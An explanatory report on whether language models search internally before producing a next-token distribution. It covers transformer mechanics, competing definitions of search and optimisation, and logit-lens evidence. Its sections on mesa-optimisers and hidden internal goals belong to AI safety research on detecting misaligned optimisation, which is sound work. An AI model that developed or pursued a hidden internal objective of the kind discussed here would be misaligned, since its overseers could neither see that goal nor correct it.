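# Whether language models search internally before choosing a next-token distribution, and how to detect search from outside

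## How a language model produces its next-token distribution

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the full set of probabilities, which sum to 1, is the next-token distribution. The network computes this distribution in one forward pass, which runs the input through all its layers once. Ordinary code then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers disagree about whether a forward pass ever contains a search, meaning a process that represents several candidates, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to determine the output.

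In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson (2024) doubted that any workable definition of search would help researchers find search algorithms inside neural networks. A commenter on the essay suggested that language models already search when they score all the tokens at each step and end up with the one that seems most probable. The commenter added that models can also search in text, quite reliably, when a user asks them to list ten options, rate each and choose the best.

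Another participant replied that it was best to stay agnostic about internal search, but added that the relevant search would be over whole distributions of tokens rather than the single output token, and that a model can produce one distribution without any search. The same participant granted that search run by a scaffold (ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and decides what to do with its outputs) would be much easier to identify, but thought it hard to judge how powerful that search is without understanding the model's internals.

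Whether a model searches internally matters because search can find options far from anything in the training data. Hudson also describes the hope that whoever finds the search process could identify its goal and perhaps change that goal. *Searching for Search*, an earlier post from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that many alignment researchers seem to consider such internal optimisation one of the field's biggest concerns.

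### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each entry has a row in a learned table called the embedding matrix. In gpt-oss-120b, a row is a list of 2,880 numbers, and the network's computation at each position in the text starts from the row for the token there.

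The list then passes through 36 layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the stream at the center of its account of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing itself, and later layers get their input from it. Because the vector is long, different layers can use different directions in it without disturbing one another. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. A single residual stream can therefore hold several things at once, possibly including several candidates for the next token.

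The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. At a given position, each attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results, each scaled by its weight (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Each of its units responds to some pattern in the running vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

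Some details vary between models. In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward part consists of 128 separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores all the experts and uses the top four. The model therefore scores options and selects among them inside a forward pass, but the options are parts of the network rather than text the model might write. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream in its V4 models, so each position carries several parallel vectors, which the network mixes between layers. "One running vector" is therefore a simplification for some recent models, though each V4 layer still takes in a single vector of the ordinary size.

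### One prompt through a forward pass

Suppose a model has one layer, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of four words: *the*, *dog*, *chased* and *cat*. The prompt is "the dog chased the". The numbers in this example are invented.

The next word depends on the vector at the last position, which starts as the embedding of *the*, say (1, 0). In this toy model, the first number means "a noun comes next" and the second means "cat rather than dog". Individual numbers in a real model's vectors seldom have such clear meanings.

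The attention head at the last position assigns weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four words of the prompt. Suppose *dog* contributes the vector (0, 1), since the dog is already in the sentence as the chaser, *chased* contributes (1, 0), since chasing needs an object, and *the* contributes (0, 0). The weighted sum is (0.2, 0.6), and adding it to the stream gives (1.2, 0.6). The feed-forward part takes this vector as input and adds (0.8, 0.4), so the final vector is (2, 1).

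The model uses another learned table, the unembedding matrix, to turn that vector into a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. In this example, the entries are (−1, 0) for *the*, (1, −1) for *dog*, (0, 0) for *chased* and (1, 1) for *cat*. The model multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in a word's entry, then adds the products. The score for *cat* is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The other scores are 1 for *dog*, 0 for *chased* and −2 for *the*.

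Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(cat) = e³ / (e⁻² + e¹ + e⁰ + e³) = 20.09 / 23.94 ≈ 0.84

The last row of the table gives the full distribution. The two rows above it show the distributions produced by applying the unembedding and softmax earlier in the forward pass, which the model never does.

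| Stage | Running vector | the | dog | chased | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After embedding | (1, 0) | 5% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| After attention | (1.2, 0.6) | 3% | 20% | 11% | 66% |
| After feed-forward | (2, 1) | 1% | 11% | 4% | 84% |

The first row uses only the last word of the prompt. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could do no better, because it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The model needs attention to use earlier words in the prompt, such as "dog".

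No step in the layer compares *dog* with *cat*, even though the table shows them starting level and one pulling ahead. The layer adds two vectors, and the scores change according to how those vectors line up with the unembedding matrix. Softmax makes each probability depend on all the scores but never changes their order. The commenter's first kind of search, scoring every token, is the multiplication by the unembedding matrix followed by softmax. Every transformer language model does this, however simple the rules it has learned, so it can't distinguish a model that searches from one that doesn't.

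Real models show a similar narrowing. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Applying the unembedding directly to the early layers reveals almost nothing, because the information there is not yet in the form that the unembedding uses. They therefore trained a correction for each layer that converts the running vector into that form. With the correction, the model's final top token was already the leading candidate, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, at about 20% of positions after the first layer. This rose to about 35% by the end of the first phase, which on average covers the first fifth of the layers. Over the next three fifths, the layers concentrated the probability on fewer candidates. In the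 last fifth, they converted the top token into the form that the unembedding uses. In larger models, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase.

These results make it plausible that several candidate tokens are present at once in a real forward pass, but they don't show how the model settles on one. The researchers trained each correction to reproduce the model's final output, so a good reading at layer 5 shows that the information can be recovered there, but later layers may or may not use it in that form. The toy model also narrows two candidates to one, and does so by addition.

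### Sampling and stored activations

The forward pass ends with the distribution. Ordinary code then picks a token from it, which is called sampling. In the toy case, the code could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and assign the first 0.01 of that range to *the*, the next 0.11 to *dog*, the next 0.04 to *chased* and the rest to *cat*. A draw of 0.05 would give "the dog chased the dog". The code can also be set to skip the draw and take the most probable token. The commenter's description of models covers only this setting, while Ferrando and colleagues describe the general case, where the code samples from the whole distribution.

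Once the code has added the new token, the text is five tokens long and the next pass begins. This pass doesn't need to repeat the work on the first four tokens, because the software has saved the vectors that attention will need from every position at every layer. Later positions use these stored activations directly. Engineers call them the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that attention works with. The cache gets large with long texts. DeepSeek designed V4 to handle a million tokens and reports that, at that length, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, partly because the model compresses the entries for neighbouring tokens into one.

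Attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. When the toy model processed *dog*, it had no access to *chased*. Whatever it computed at *dog* stayed in the store, and the model used it when processing the final *the*.

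*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a standard transformer's components pass information, across layers as well as positions. If one layer produced candidates and a later layer evaluated them, the residual stream would have to carry those candidates in some form, so a researcher with access to the activations would at least know where to look for them.

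### Where a search could take place

The smallest computation that could contain a search is the forward pass at a single position. At the final *the*, a larger model might represent *dog* and *cat* as separate candidates, compute how well each fits the sentence, and strengthen the better fit in later layers. The search would have to finish within a fixed number of layers, and the candidates would exist only as activations. Someone who saw only the output would still see a list of probabilities.

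A search could also spread across many positions through the stored activations. While processing *chased*, the network could form candidates for what the dog is chasing, and attention at later positions could retrieve and compare them. This allows more computation than a single position does, and it makes longer candidates more plausible, such as a phrase that the model will not finish for another ten tokens. The search is still internal because the candidates do not appear in the text.

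Written reasoning text is a third place, and the commenter's second example belongs here. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each token they write becomes input for the next pass. If the text lists several options and rates them, a reader can see the candidates. The text can be very long. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two gpt-oss models, used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average on AIME, a mathematics competition. Changing its reasoning setting from low to high made it write more and raised its score on the 2024 problems from 42.1% to 92.1% without tools. But a long chain of thought is not necessarily a search, because it may follow a single line of working from start to finish.

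This route also overlaps with the previous one, because chain-of-thought tokens produce stored activations like any other tokens. A model could therefore write about two options while its activations represent a third.

Finally, search can happen in the scaffold, the code that calls the model. A short program could ask a model for five endings to "the dog chased the", ask it to rate each one, and print the best. The comparison is in the program's own code, so anyone with the code can find it. But every call to the model still involves forward passes, each of which may or may not contain a search of its own. Two scaffolds with identical code could therefore differ greatly in what they can find, depending on the model they call. This is why the participant who thought scaffold search was easy to identify still thought its power was hard to judge.

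## What counts as search

Most available definitions of internal search come from research on whether training can produce a model that itself optimises. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low error. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is called a mesa-optimiser.

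Whether a system counts as searching under this definition depends on the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most image classifiers don't search either, since training found weights that classify well and the network only applies them. Their example of a network that does search is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built in a tree search over predicted future states.

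Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he didn't want a definition based on behaviour, because a model that searches and a model with a large collection of heuristics can produce identical results on the training data yet may act very differently in a new situation. For example, in mazes, which the paper also discusses, one program could store the list of turns through a particular maze, and another could search for a path through any maze. Both would solve that particular maze, but only the program that searches could solve a different one. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so it might be easier to predict how a model will behave than what it will contain. Hubinger agreed that training selects mostly on behaviour, but replied that when two models behave identically in training, the training process's bias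 toward certain kinds of internals, such as simple ones, determines which model it produces.

However, even very simple operations can count as "searching". A program that picks the largest of ten numbers seems to qualify, because it goes through a space of ten elements and returns the highest-scoring one. The expert router in gpt-oss-120b seems to qualify for the same reason. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, say that an attention layer might technically qualify too, since it scans over many inputs and reweighs them, but they consider this an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

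Defining search as requiring an explicit objective may exclude too much. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimisers, but a person planning a trip may not have a formula for a good trip anywhere in their brain. They also concede that nobody has a general, precise definition of an optimiser, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to that paper because he thought the word "optimiser" covered two different things. A selection process can try any option in its space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final choice matters. The 2019 definition of an optimiser covers only this kind of process. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly a hundred routes and keep the best,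 and every adjustment affects which routes remain open.

A thermostat is a controller that compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The setting is an explicit target, but the thermostat doesn't compare candidates. Demski suspects that guided missiles work similarly, even when they use a simple model of the world to track their target, because their steering probably comes from formulas. A system can therefore represent a goal, and even predict what its target will do, without searching.

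Chess programs combine selection and control. The program makes one move at a time and can't take it back, which is control. To choose each move, it tries out many possibilities in its own model of the game, which is selection. Text generation is also a sequence of choices that can't be taken back, because once the sampling code has added a token, later passes have to continue from it. A model that writes a coherent poem is therefore a successful controller, and internal search is only one possible explanation of its success.

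Demski tried several ways to draw a precise boundary between selection and control, but each ran into counterexamples. One criterion was how difficult it is to evaluate an option. If evaluation is infeasible, the system has to commit to an untested option, which is pure control. If it takes almost no computation, the system can check every option and output the best. But a thermostat with perfect information is still a controller, and chess programs search even though they can only estimate how good a move is. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Hudson points out that one could describe even a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down".

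### Optimising in advance or on the spot

Another way to divide up optimisation is by when it happens. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge calls a system a direct optimiser if it works out the best response to each new situation as it arises. An amortised optimiser has already learned a function from situations to good responses, and it only has to apply that function. The name comes from spreading the cost of learning over all the later uses. If x is a situation, y is a response and L measures how bad the response is, the difference is:

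direct: for each new x, find the y that makes L(x, y) smallest

amortised: during training, find the weights w that make L(x, f_w(x)) smallest on average; afterwards, answer each new x with f_w(x)

Ordinary supervised learning is amortised, and so is the next-token training of language models. Millidge's classic example of a direct optimiser is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and their consequences before each decision. Given only the rules of chess and enough computing power, it can play arbitrarily well, whereas an amortised player would need to train on millions of games. With more time, a direct optimiser can also arrive at behaviour quite unlike anything it did before, while an amortised one is limited by how well its learned function generalises.

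Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when it pays to search on the spot. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend and must prepare the model for N situations, each of which needs its own strategy. Producing a model that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations:

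bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 10 bits of training, so the model can do at most 100 bits of search. With 5 situations, a model that doesn't search gets 200 bits for each, and a model that searches as much as possible gets 100. With 100 situations, the model that doesn't search gets only 10 bits for each, and the one that searches still gets 100. Diverse tasks therefore favour search, at least under simplifying assumptions that the paper calls questionable. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess programs at the time of the paper used an explicit tree search.

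An amortised language model could still search internally, because the function it has learned could contain a direct optimiser. Millidge treats this possibility as the question of mesa-optimisers. He also notes that many systems combine amortised and direct optimisation. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses learned networks to suggest moves and estimate positions within a tree search.

### Shrinking a space of candidates

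*Searching for Search*, by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus, describes search more generally, as shrinking a large space of candidates to a single solution that meets some criteria. Going from 2^N candidates to one takes N bits of information. In binary search, for example, a program finds a name in an alphabetical list of a million by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. Each comparison provides one bit, and 20 comparisons are enough because 2^20 is just over a million.

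The number of bits measures how much a process narrowed the options, but not how it did so. Choosing one token from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits, whether the network compared candidates or followed a simple rule. In every layer, the router selects four of 128 experts, one of about 10.7 million possible combinations, which takes about 23 bits. Dupuis and janus raise a similar difficulty with image classifiers, which turn a huge range of possible images into a distribution concentrated on one class. This also narrows the options, but it doesn't seem to be the kind of optimisation that worries people.

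One suggested way to identify search is to ask where the information that determines the answer comes from. In a lookup table, all of it comes from whoever filled in the table. Binary search gets it from comparisons it makes as it runs, though it relies on someone having sorted the list beforehand.

The post also counts constraints and subproblems as candidates. People rarely solve a hard problem by listing complete solutions and scoring them. A chess player may look for threats instead, because any successful plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip can work out how to book a flight and get to the airport before worrying much about the destination. In searches like these, a complete solution might appear only at the end.

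Internal search can be hard to find because a model may not compare the options a researcher expects. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) discusses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and gives "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes for the next line. A model might compare those two words, or it might weigh requirements, such as a rhyme with "grab it" and a character who would want a carrot, and reach "rabbit" without representing "habit". A researcher who looked only for competing rhyme words would miss the second kind of search.

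Compression creates a similar problem. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. A network could likewise search over compact concepts of its own. According to Dupuis and janus, the more compressed these concepts are, the harder it should be to distinguish them from noise.

### Steps of search without a search module

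If candidates can be almost anything, a definition has to be very broad to include every kind of search. Hudson reached such a definition by comparing three methods. "Babble and prune" generates options at random, evaluates them, and uses the best to guide the next round. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly modifies a single option. Binary search starts with the whole space and keeps cutting it in half.

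To cover all three, Hudson defined search as a process that generates sets of options from an input or background assumptions, repeatedly uses those sets to generate new ones, and stops when it has chosen a single action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between, and the process can consider them one at a time or in groups. Hudson believed this definition covered everything one could reasonably call search, but called it useless because it gives so little guidance on what to look for in a network. On a generous reading, even the toy forward pass for "the dog chased the" satisfies it, since each addition to the vector gives a new set of probabilities and the sampling code then chooses a word.

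A tighter definition could miss the particular search that a network has learned. Hudson therefore proposed looking for the smaller steps from which searches are built. Some change the set of options:

- generating new options or eliminating existing ones
- modifying options
- merging several options into fewer, or splitting them into more
- selecting a subset to carry forward, including the final choice

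The remaining steps are evaluating (giving options scores), comparing (ranking them without scores), rearranging (changing how they are grouped or ordered), and "thinking" (changing how the process considers the input while the options stay the same). Each step has a clearer definition than search as a whole. A researcher who found one step could use it to look for others, and might see them accumulate during training.

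Hudson acknowledges that the steps can be ambiguous. Merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could describe the same computation differently. Hudson still expects that finding a step such as evaluating or modifying would be strong evidence of search. That seems too optimistic for evaluating, because an image classifier gives every label a score and few people would call that a search. The evidence would be much stronger if the scores fed into a later choice among the same options.

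Hobbhahn and Peigné give a reason to expect search steps without a separate search module. A chess grandmaster with one second to move probably relies on heuristics rather than a tree search, and many of those heuristics came from searching carefully in earlier games. They expect neural networks to similarly mix heuristics with pieces of various optimisation procedures. If so, researchers should not expect a clear line between models that search and models that don't. Monte Carlo tree search can play both chess and Go, but Hobbhahn and Peigné expected GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to use different internal circuits when asked for a move in each game.

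*Searching for Search* gives a reason to expect more separation. A search that works for many goals must take the goal as an input, so one part of the network might supply the goal while another searches. Even a system with a single overall goal could benefit from this arrangement if it breaks problems into subproblems, because each subproblem has its own target. Separate parts are also easier to change without breaking the others, like functions in a computer program.

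The two views differ over how a search would be laid out in the network, and experiments could settle that. A definition of search doesn't have to require a module, because a computation spread across the whole network would still be a search if it evaluated candidates and used the results.

### Six test cases

Monte Carlo tree search meets every definition of search. In chess, the program builds a tree of possible moves and replies. In each round, it follows a promising line, adds a new position at the end, and estimates how good that position is, either by playing on at random or by using a learned evaluation. It then updates its record for every move along the line. After many rounds, it plays the move with the best record.

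The table compares this with simpler processes. Some verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest come from applying the definitions as literally as possible. The "shrinking" column shows only whether a process narrows a space of possibilities.

| Process | High scores on an explicit objective | Selection | Direct optimisation | Shrinking | Repeatedly updated options |
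|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Image classifier | No | No | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest of ten numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binary search | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the disagreement is about the top three rows, where a process arrives at one output without trying alternatives. It is debatable whether binary search counts under the 2019 definition, because its only objective is to find a match, and its comparisons determine which half to keep rather than how good an entry is.

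Under these definitions, picking the largest of ten numbers counts as search, which is awkward for a different reason. It groups taking a maximum with tree search, even though taking a maximum can't find an option that wasn't already on the list and nobody worries that a model might do it. An image classifier usually ends with this operation, when ordinary code picks the label with the highest score, and so does a language model when the sampling code always takes the most probable token. In both cases, the network's work is computing the scores.

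Lookup tables also show why anyone who claims that a program searches has to specify the candidates. A program might use binary search to find the right row of a table and then print the answer stored there. It has searched over rows but not over answers, because it never compared one answer with another.

### A four-level standard

A graded standard avoids having to put a maximum and a tree search in the same category. It has four levels:

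1. **Look-ahead:** the model represents a future item, such as a later word, and uses it to choose the present output.
2. **Several candidates:** the model represents more than one option.
3. **Search:** the model evaluates the candidates, and the evaluation decides the output.
4. **General-purpose search:** the same procedure works when the goal changes.

The definition of look-ahead follows *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The model must internally represent a future token at an earlier position, and that representation must causally influence all the tokens leading up to the future one. In the carrot couplet, the model would represent "rabbit" early and write a line that leads to it. The alternative is improvisation, where the model writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end.

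*What's the plan?* (2026) divides the requirement in two. The early representation must help cause the model to produce the goal word, and the words in between must make the goal word more likely. It also distinguishes implicit planning, in hidden activations, from explicit planning, in the model's output.

The words "and uses it" are essential. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes evidence that information is present from evidence that the model uses it. In its experiments, most of the models encoded information suitable for planning at a line break, but only Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, relied on it there.

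These papers call the behaviour planning, but it requires only one candidate. A model could select "rabbit" by association with "carrot" and then write towards it without evaluating any alternative.

At the second level, a model might represent both "rabbit" and "habit" merely because both rhyme with "grab it". It reaches the third level only if it also evaluates how well each word would fit and uses the result to choose between them. This evaluation has to happen before the final scoring of the whole vocabulary and change the distribution that comes out. The final scoring doesn't count as this evaluation, and neither does growth in one candidate's probability, as the toy forward pass showed. In this report, "search" without a qualifier means the third level.

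*Searching for Search* calls the fourth level general-purpose search and describes it as the most concerning kind. In Monte Carlo tree search, a programmer can replace the function that evaluates positions, and the same procedure will then look for losing chess moves instead of winning ones. Binary search can find any name in an alphabetical list, but it can't find the longest name, because its comparisons depend on alphabetical order. The fourth level is therefore a matter of degree, and claims about it should state what range of goals the procedure can handle. It also presupposes the third level. Elimination, for example, can solve any new set of simultaneous equations that has a solution, but it doesn't qualify because it calculates the answer without comparing candidates.

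Search doesn't require look-ahead. A model could compare *dog* and *cat* as the next word without representing anything beyond it. Evidence that a model doesn't look ahead therefore wouldn't rule out a search among next words. Nor would finding look-ahead show that the model ever considered an alternative.

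## Whether the search would be over tokens, distributions or continuations

A search inside a language model could compare tokens, probability distributions or continuations. Suppose the text so far is "She handles financial records, so she is". A search over tokens would compare single tokens, such as *an* and *a*. A search over distributions would compare different ways to divide probability among all the tokens, such as 0.7 for *an* and 0.3 for *a*, or 0.5 for each. A search over continuations would compare sequences of tokens that could follow, such as "an accountant at a bank" and "a bookkeeper for two charities".

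| Search space | One candidate | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | *an* | 50,257 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019 |
| Distributions | *an* 0.7, *a* 0.3, everything else 0 | Infinite |
| Five-token continuations | "an accountant at a bank" | About 3 × 10²³ in GPT-2 |

*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) gives the number of possible continuations of length k as V^k, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are infinitely many possible next-token distributions, because probabilities vary continuously. Even if probabilities are restricted to whole percentages, a four-word vocabulary allows 176,851 distributions.

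The most probable next token may not begin the most probable continuation. If the next noun were *bookkeeper* with probability 0.4, *accountant* with 0.35 and *auditor* with 0.25, the most probable next token would be *an*, at 0.6, but the most probable two-word continuation would be "a bookkeeper". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) formally separates the two problems. A model may compute every next-token probability efficiently even though finding its most probable complete text is hard.

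### Scoring every token

The commenter on Hudson's essay counted scoring every token as search. A chess program also scores its options, but it uses the scores only to pick a move and can then discard them. A language model's forward pass outputs the scores themselves, converted to probabilities by softmax, and ends without picking a token.

As *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains, during pretraining the model gets the true text up to each position, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This process doesn't require selecting any tokens from the model's distributions.

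The choice the commenter describes therefore happens in the sampling code. A search over tokens inside the forward pass would require an additional step, such as a comparison between *an* and *a* in the middle layers that changes the final scores.

### The argument for distributions

The participant who replied to the commenter said that the relevant search would be over distributions. The case for this starts with how pretraining grades a model. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) gives the usual log loss, which adds up a penalty over all positions in a text:

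loss = −Σ log p(next token | all tokens so far)

The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave that token. If the text continues with *an* and the model gave it 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, however the model divided the remaining 0.3. But similar contexts continue differently in different texts, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so the average loss over many texts depends on the whole distribution.

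The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. With two possible tokens, let p be the true probability of *an* and q the model's. The expected loss is:

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. For any number of tokens, the expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can avoid, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

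Sampling happens after the forward pass and doesn't affect the pretraining loss, so pretraining rewards a model for producing a good distribution, not for picking a good token. If an internal search makes the final decision about the output, it has to choose between distributions.

The participant's argument is right about what the model outputs, but a search can compare one kind of thing and output another. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, explores long lines of play and returns a single move. A language model could likewise compare nouns or whole sentences in its middle layers and build a distribution from the results.

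### Computing one distribution without a search

The participant also said that a model can produce a distribution without any search. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, a post about whether text predictors could contain hidden goals, describes accurate prediction as reasoning about who might have written a text. With two possible authors, that reasoning takes only arithmetic.

As an invented example, suppose a text is equally likely to be by a British or an American writer. It contains the spelling "colour", which the British writer would use with probability 0.9 and the American with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is British rises to 0.9. The text then reaches "she tripped on the", where the British writer would put *pavement* with probability 0.9 and the American with probability 0.2. The right prediction is the weighted average:

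p(pavement) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

This calculation resembles a search because it weights two hypotheses and the weights affect the answer. But both hypotheses contribute to the result, so the calculation doesn't meet the third level of the four-level standard, which requires choosing between them.

A network might not represent the two hypotheses separately. If w is the probability that the writer is British, the formula simplifies to 0.2 + 0.7w, so one number is enough. Each clue can raise or lower the log-odds that the writer is British by a fixed amount, and "colour" adds ln 9, or about 2.2. The residual stream already adds up contributions, so it could add up these changes too.

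### Choosing between *a* and *an*

The weighted average can also be taken over words that haven't been written yet. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) defines looking ahead as summing over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability. Choosing between *a* and *an* is a simple example, because the right article depends on the word after it.

Suppose, for illustration, that "She handles financial records, so she is" continues with an article followed directly by a noun, and that the noun is *accountant* with probability 0.6, *bookkeeper* with 0.3 or *auditor* with 0.1. *Accountant* and *auditor* need *an*, so the correct probability of *an* is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The table compares this with two other ways of predicting the article.

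| Method | *an* | *a* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh all three nouns | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 nats |
| Commit to *accountant* | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 nats |
| Ignore the noun | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.19 nats |

The second figure, for example, is −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01. Looking ahead to the nouns reduces the expected loss by 0.58 nats compared with ignoring them. Committing to the most likely noun is worse than not looking ahead at all, because the text continues with *a* 30% of the time and the model has given that a probability of only 0.01. If the model gave *an* a probability of exactly 1, its expected loss would be infinite.

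Log loss favours models that take account of several possible continuations over models that commit to one too early. This is a problem for the idea that a language model predicts text by planning a single continuation and then giving nearly all the probability to its first token.

This problem is smaller for a search that selects which futures are worth evaluating. If the model drops *auditor*, the least likely noun, and rescales the other two, it gives *an* a probability of 0.67, and its expected loss rises by less than 0.003 nats. There is little reason to drop any noun when there are only three, but no model could evaluate all 10²³ continuations, so one that explicitly compared futures would have to select a few.

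Programmers do something similar with beam search, an algorithm that extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. *Predictive Querying* points out that adding up the probabilities of the continuations beam search finds gives only a lower bound on the total, because the discarded continuations have some probability too. In the example, *accountant* alone contributes 0.6 of the 0.7.

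A model can also get the article right without representing any nouns, by learning that *an* follows sentences about financial records roughly 70% of the time. Researchers have measured how real models choose between *a* and *an*, but this calculation can help test for look-ahead only if something rules out such a shortcut.

### Competing distributions and successive drafts

A search over distributions would meet the third level of the standard only if the model had at least two distributions to choose between. In the example of the two writers, a model could prepare one distribution for the British writer and another for the American, check which writer fits the earlier text better, and use only that writer's distribution. It would then give *pavement* a probability of 0.9, instead of the 0.83 it gets by averaging the two. This would raise the average log loss by only about 0.02 nats, because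 the evidence already points strongly to the British writer. Averaging therefore gives a lower expected log loss than choosing, but the difference can be small when one hypothesis is much more likely than the other.

The model might instead start with a rough distribution and improve it from layer to layer. The main evidence for this comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding and softmax after each layer, as in the table for "the dog chased the". nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers.

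The very early layers often produced nonsense. Later layers guessed tokens of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better ones. One test passage was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "an aut", the middle layers favoured an ending that would make "autoreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the model favoured *million* before settling on a comma in the final layers, but the true next word was *billion*. In most cases, the eventual top token was already among the leading candidates by the middle of the network.

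Some answers appeared much later. One test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated "when people say plasma" after "Other times". The model correctly predicted the second *plasma*, but the word had a low rank until the very last layers. The information must have been in the activations, since the model used it, but the lens did not pick it up. nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only some of what the activations contain.

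The basic method is also unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language models, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens corrects for differences in how layers represent information, much like the corrections that Lombardo and colleagues trained. With it, the distributions tended to converge smoothly on the final output, and each layer achieved lower perplexity than the one before. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so the distributions improved on the same measure that pretraining uses.

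Refining one draft doesn't meet the standard for search. The model has one distribution after layer 20 and another after layer 21, but nothing in these results suggests that it keeps both and picks the better one. A layer also can't measure the loss of its draft, because the true next token is unknown when the model is running. The drafts improve because training has already adjusted each layer to make useful changes. Refining a draft would count as search under Hudson's broad definition, but that definition also covers the toy forward pass.

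A layer-by-layer search could instead work by trial and error. The model might represent a possible change to its draft, compute how well the result fits the rest of the text, and keep the change only if it fits better. The lens can't show whether this happens, because it reads out the current distribution after each layer, and trial and error could produce the same sequence of distributions as plain addition.

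One commenter on *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* saw the lens as strong evidence against search, because the middle layers are only a single linear step away from predictions. Another replied that every layer could still do some simulation and then translate the result into a distribution. A third thought this would be very wasteful, because the network would have to repeat the translation many times in each layer. They guessed that language models work more like a fuzzy lookup table, with a vast number of shallow patterns that each add their own prediction to the residual stream.

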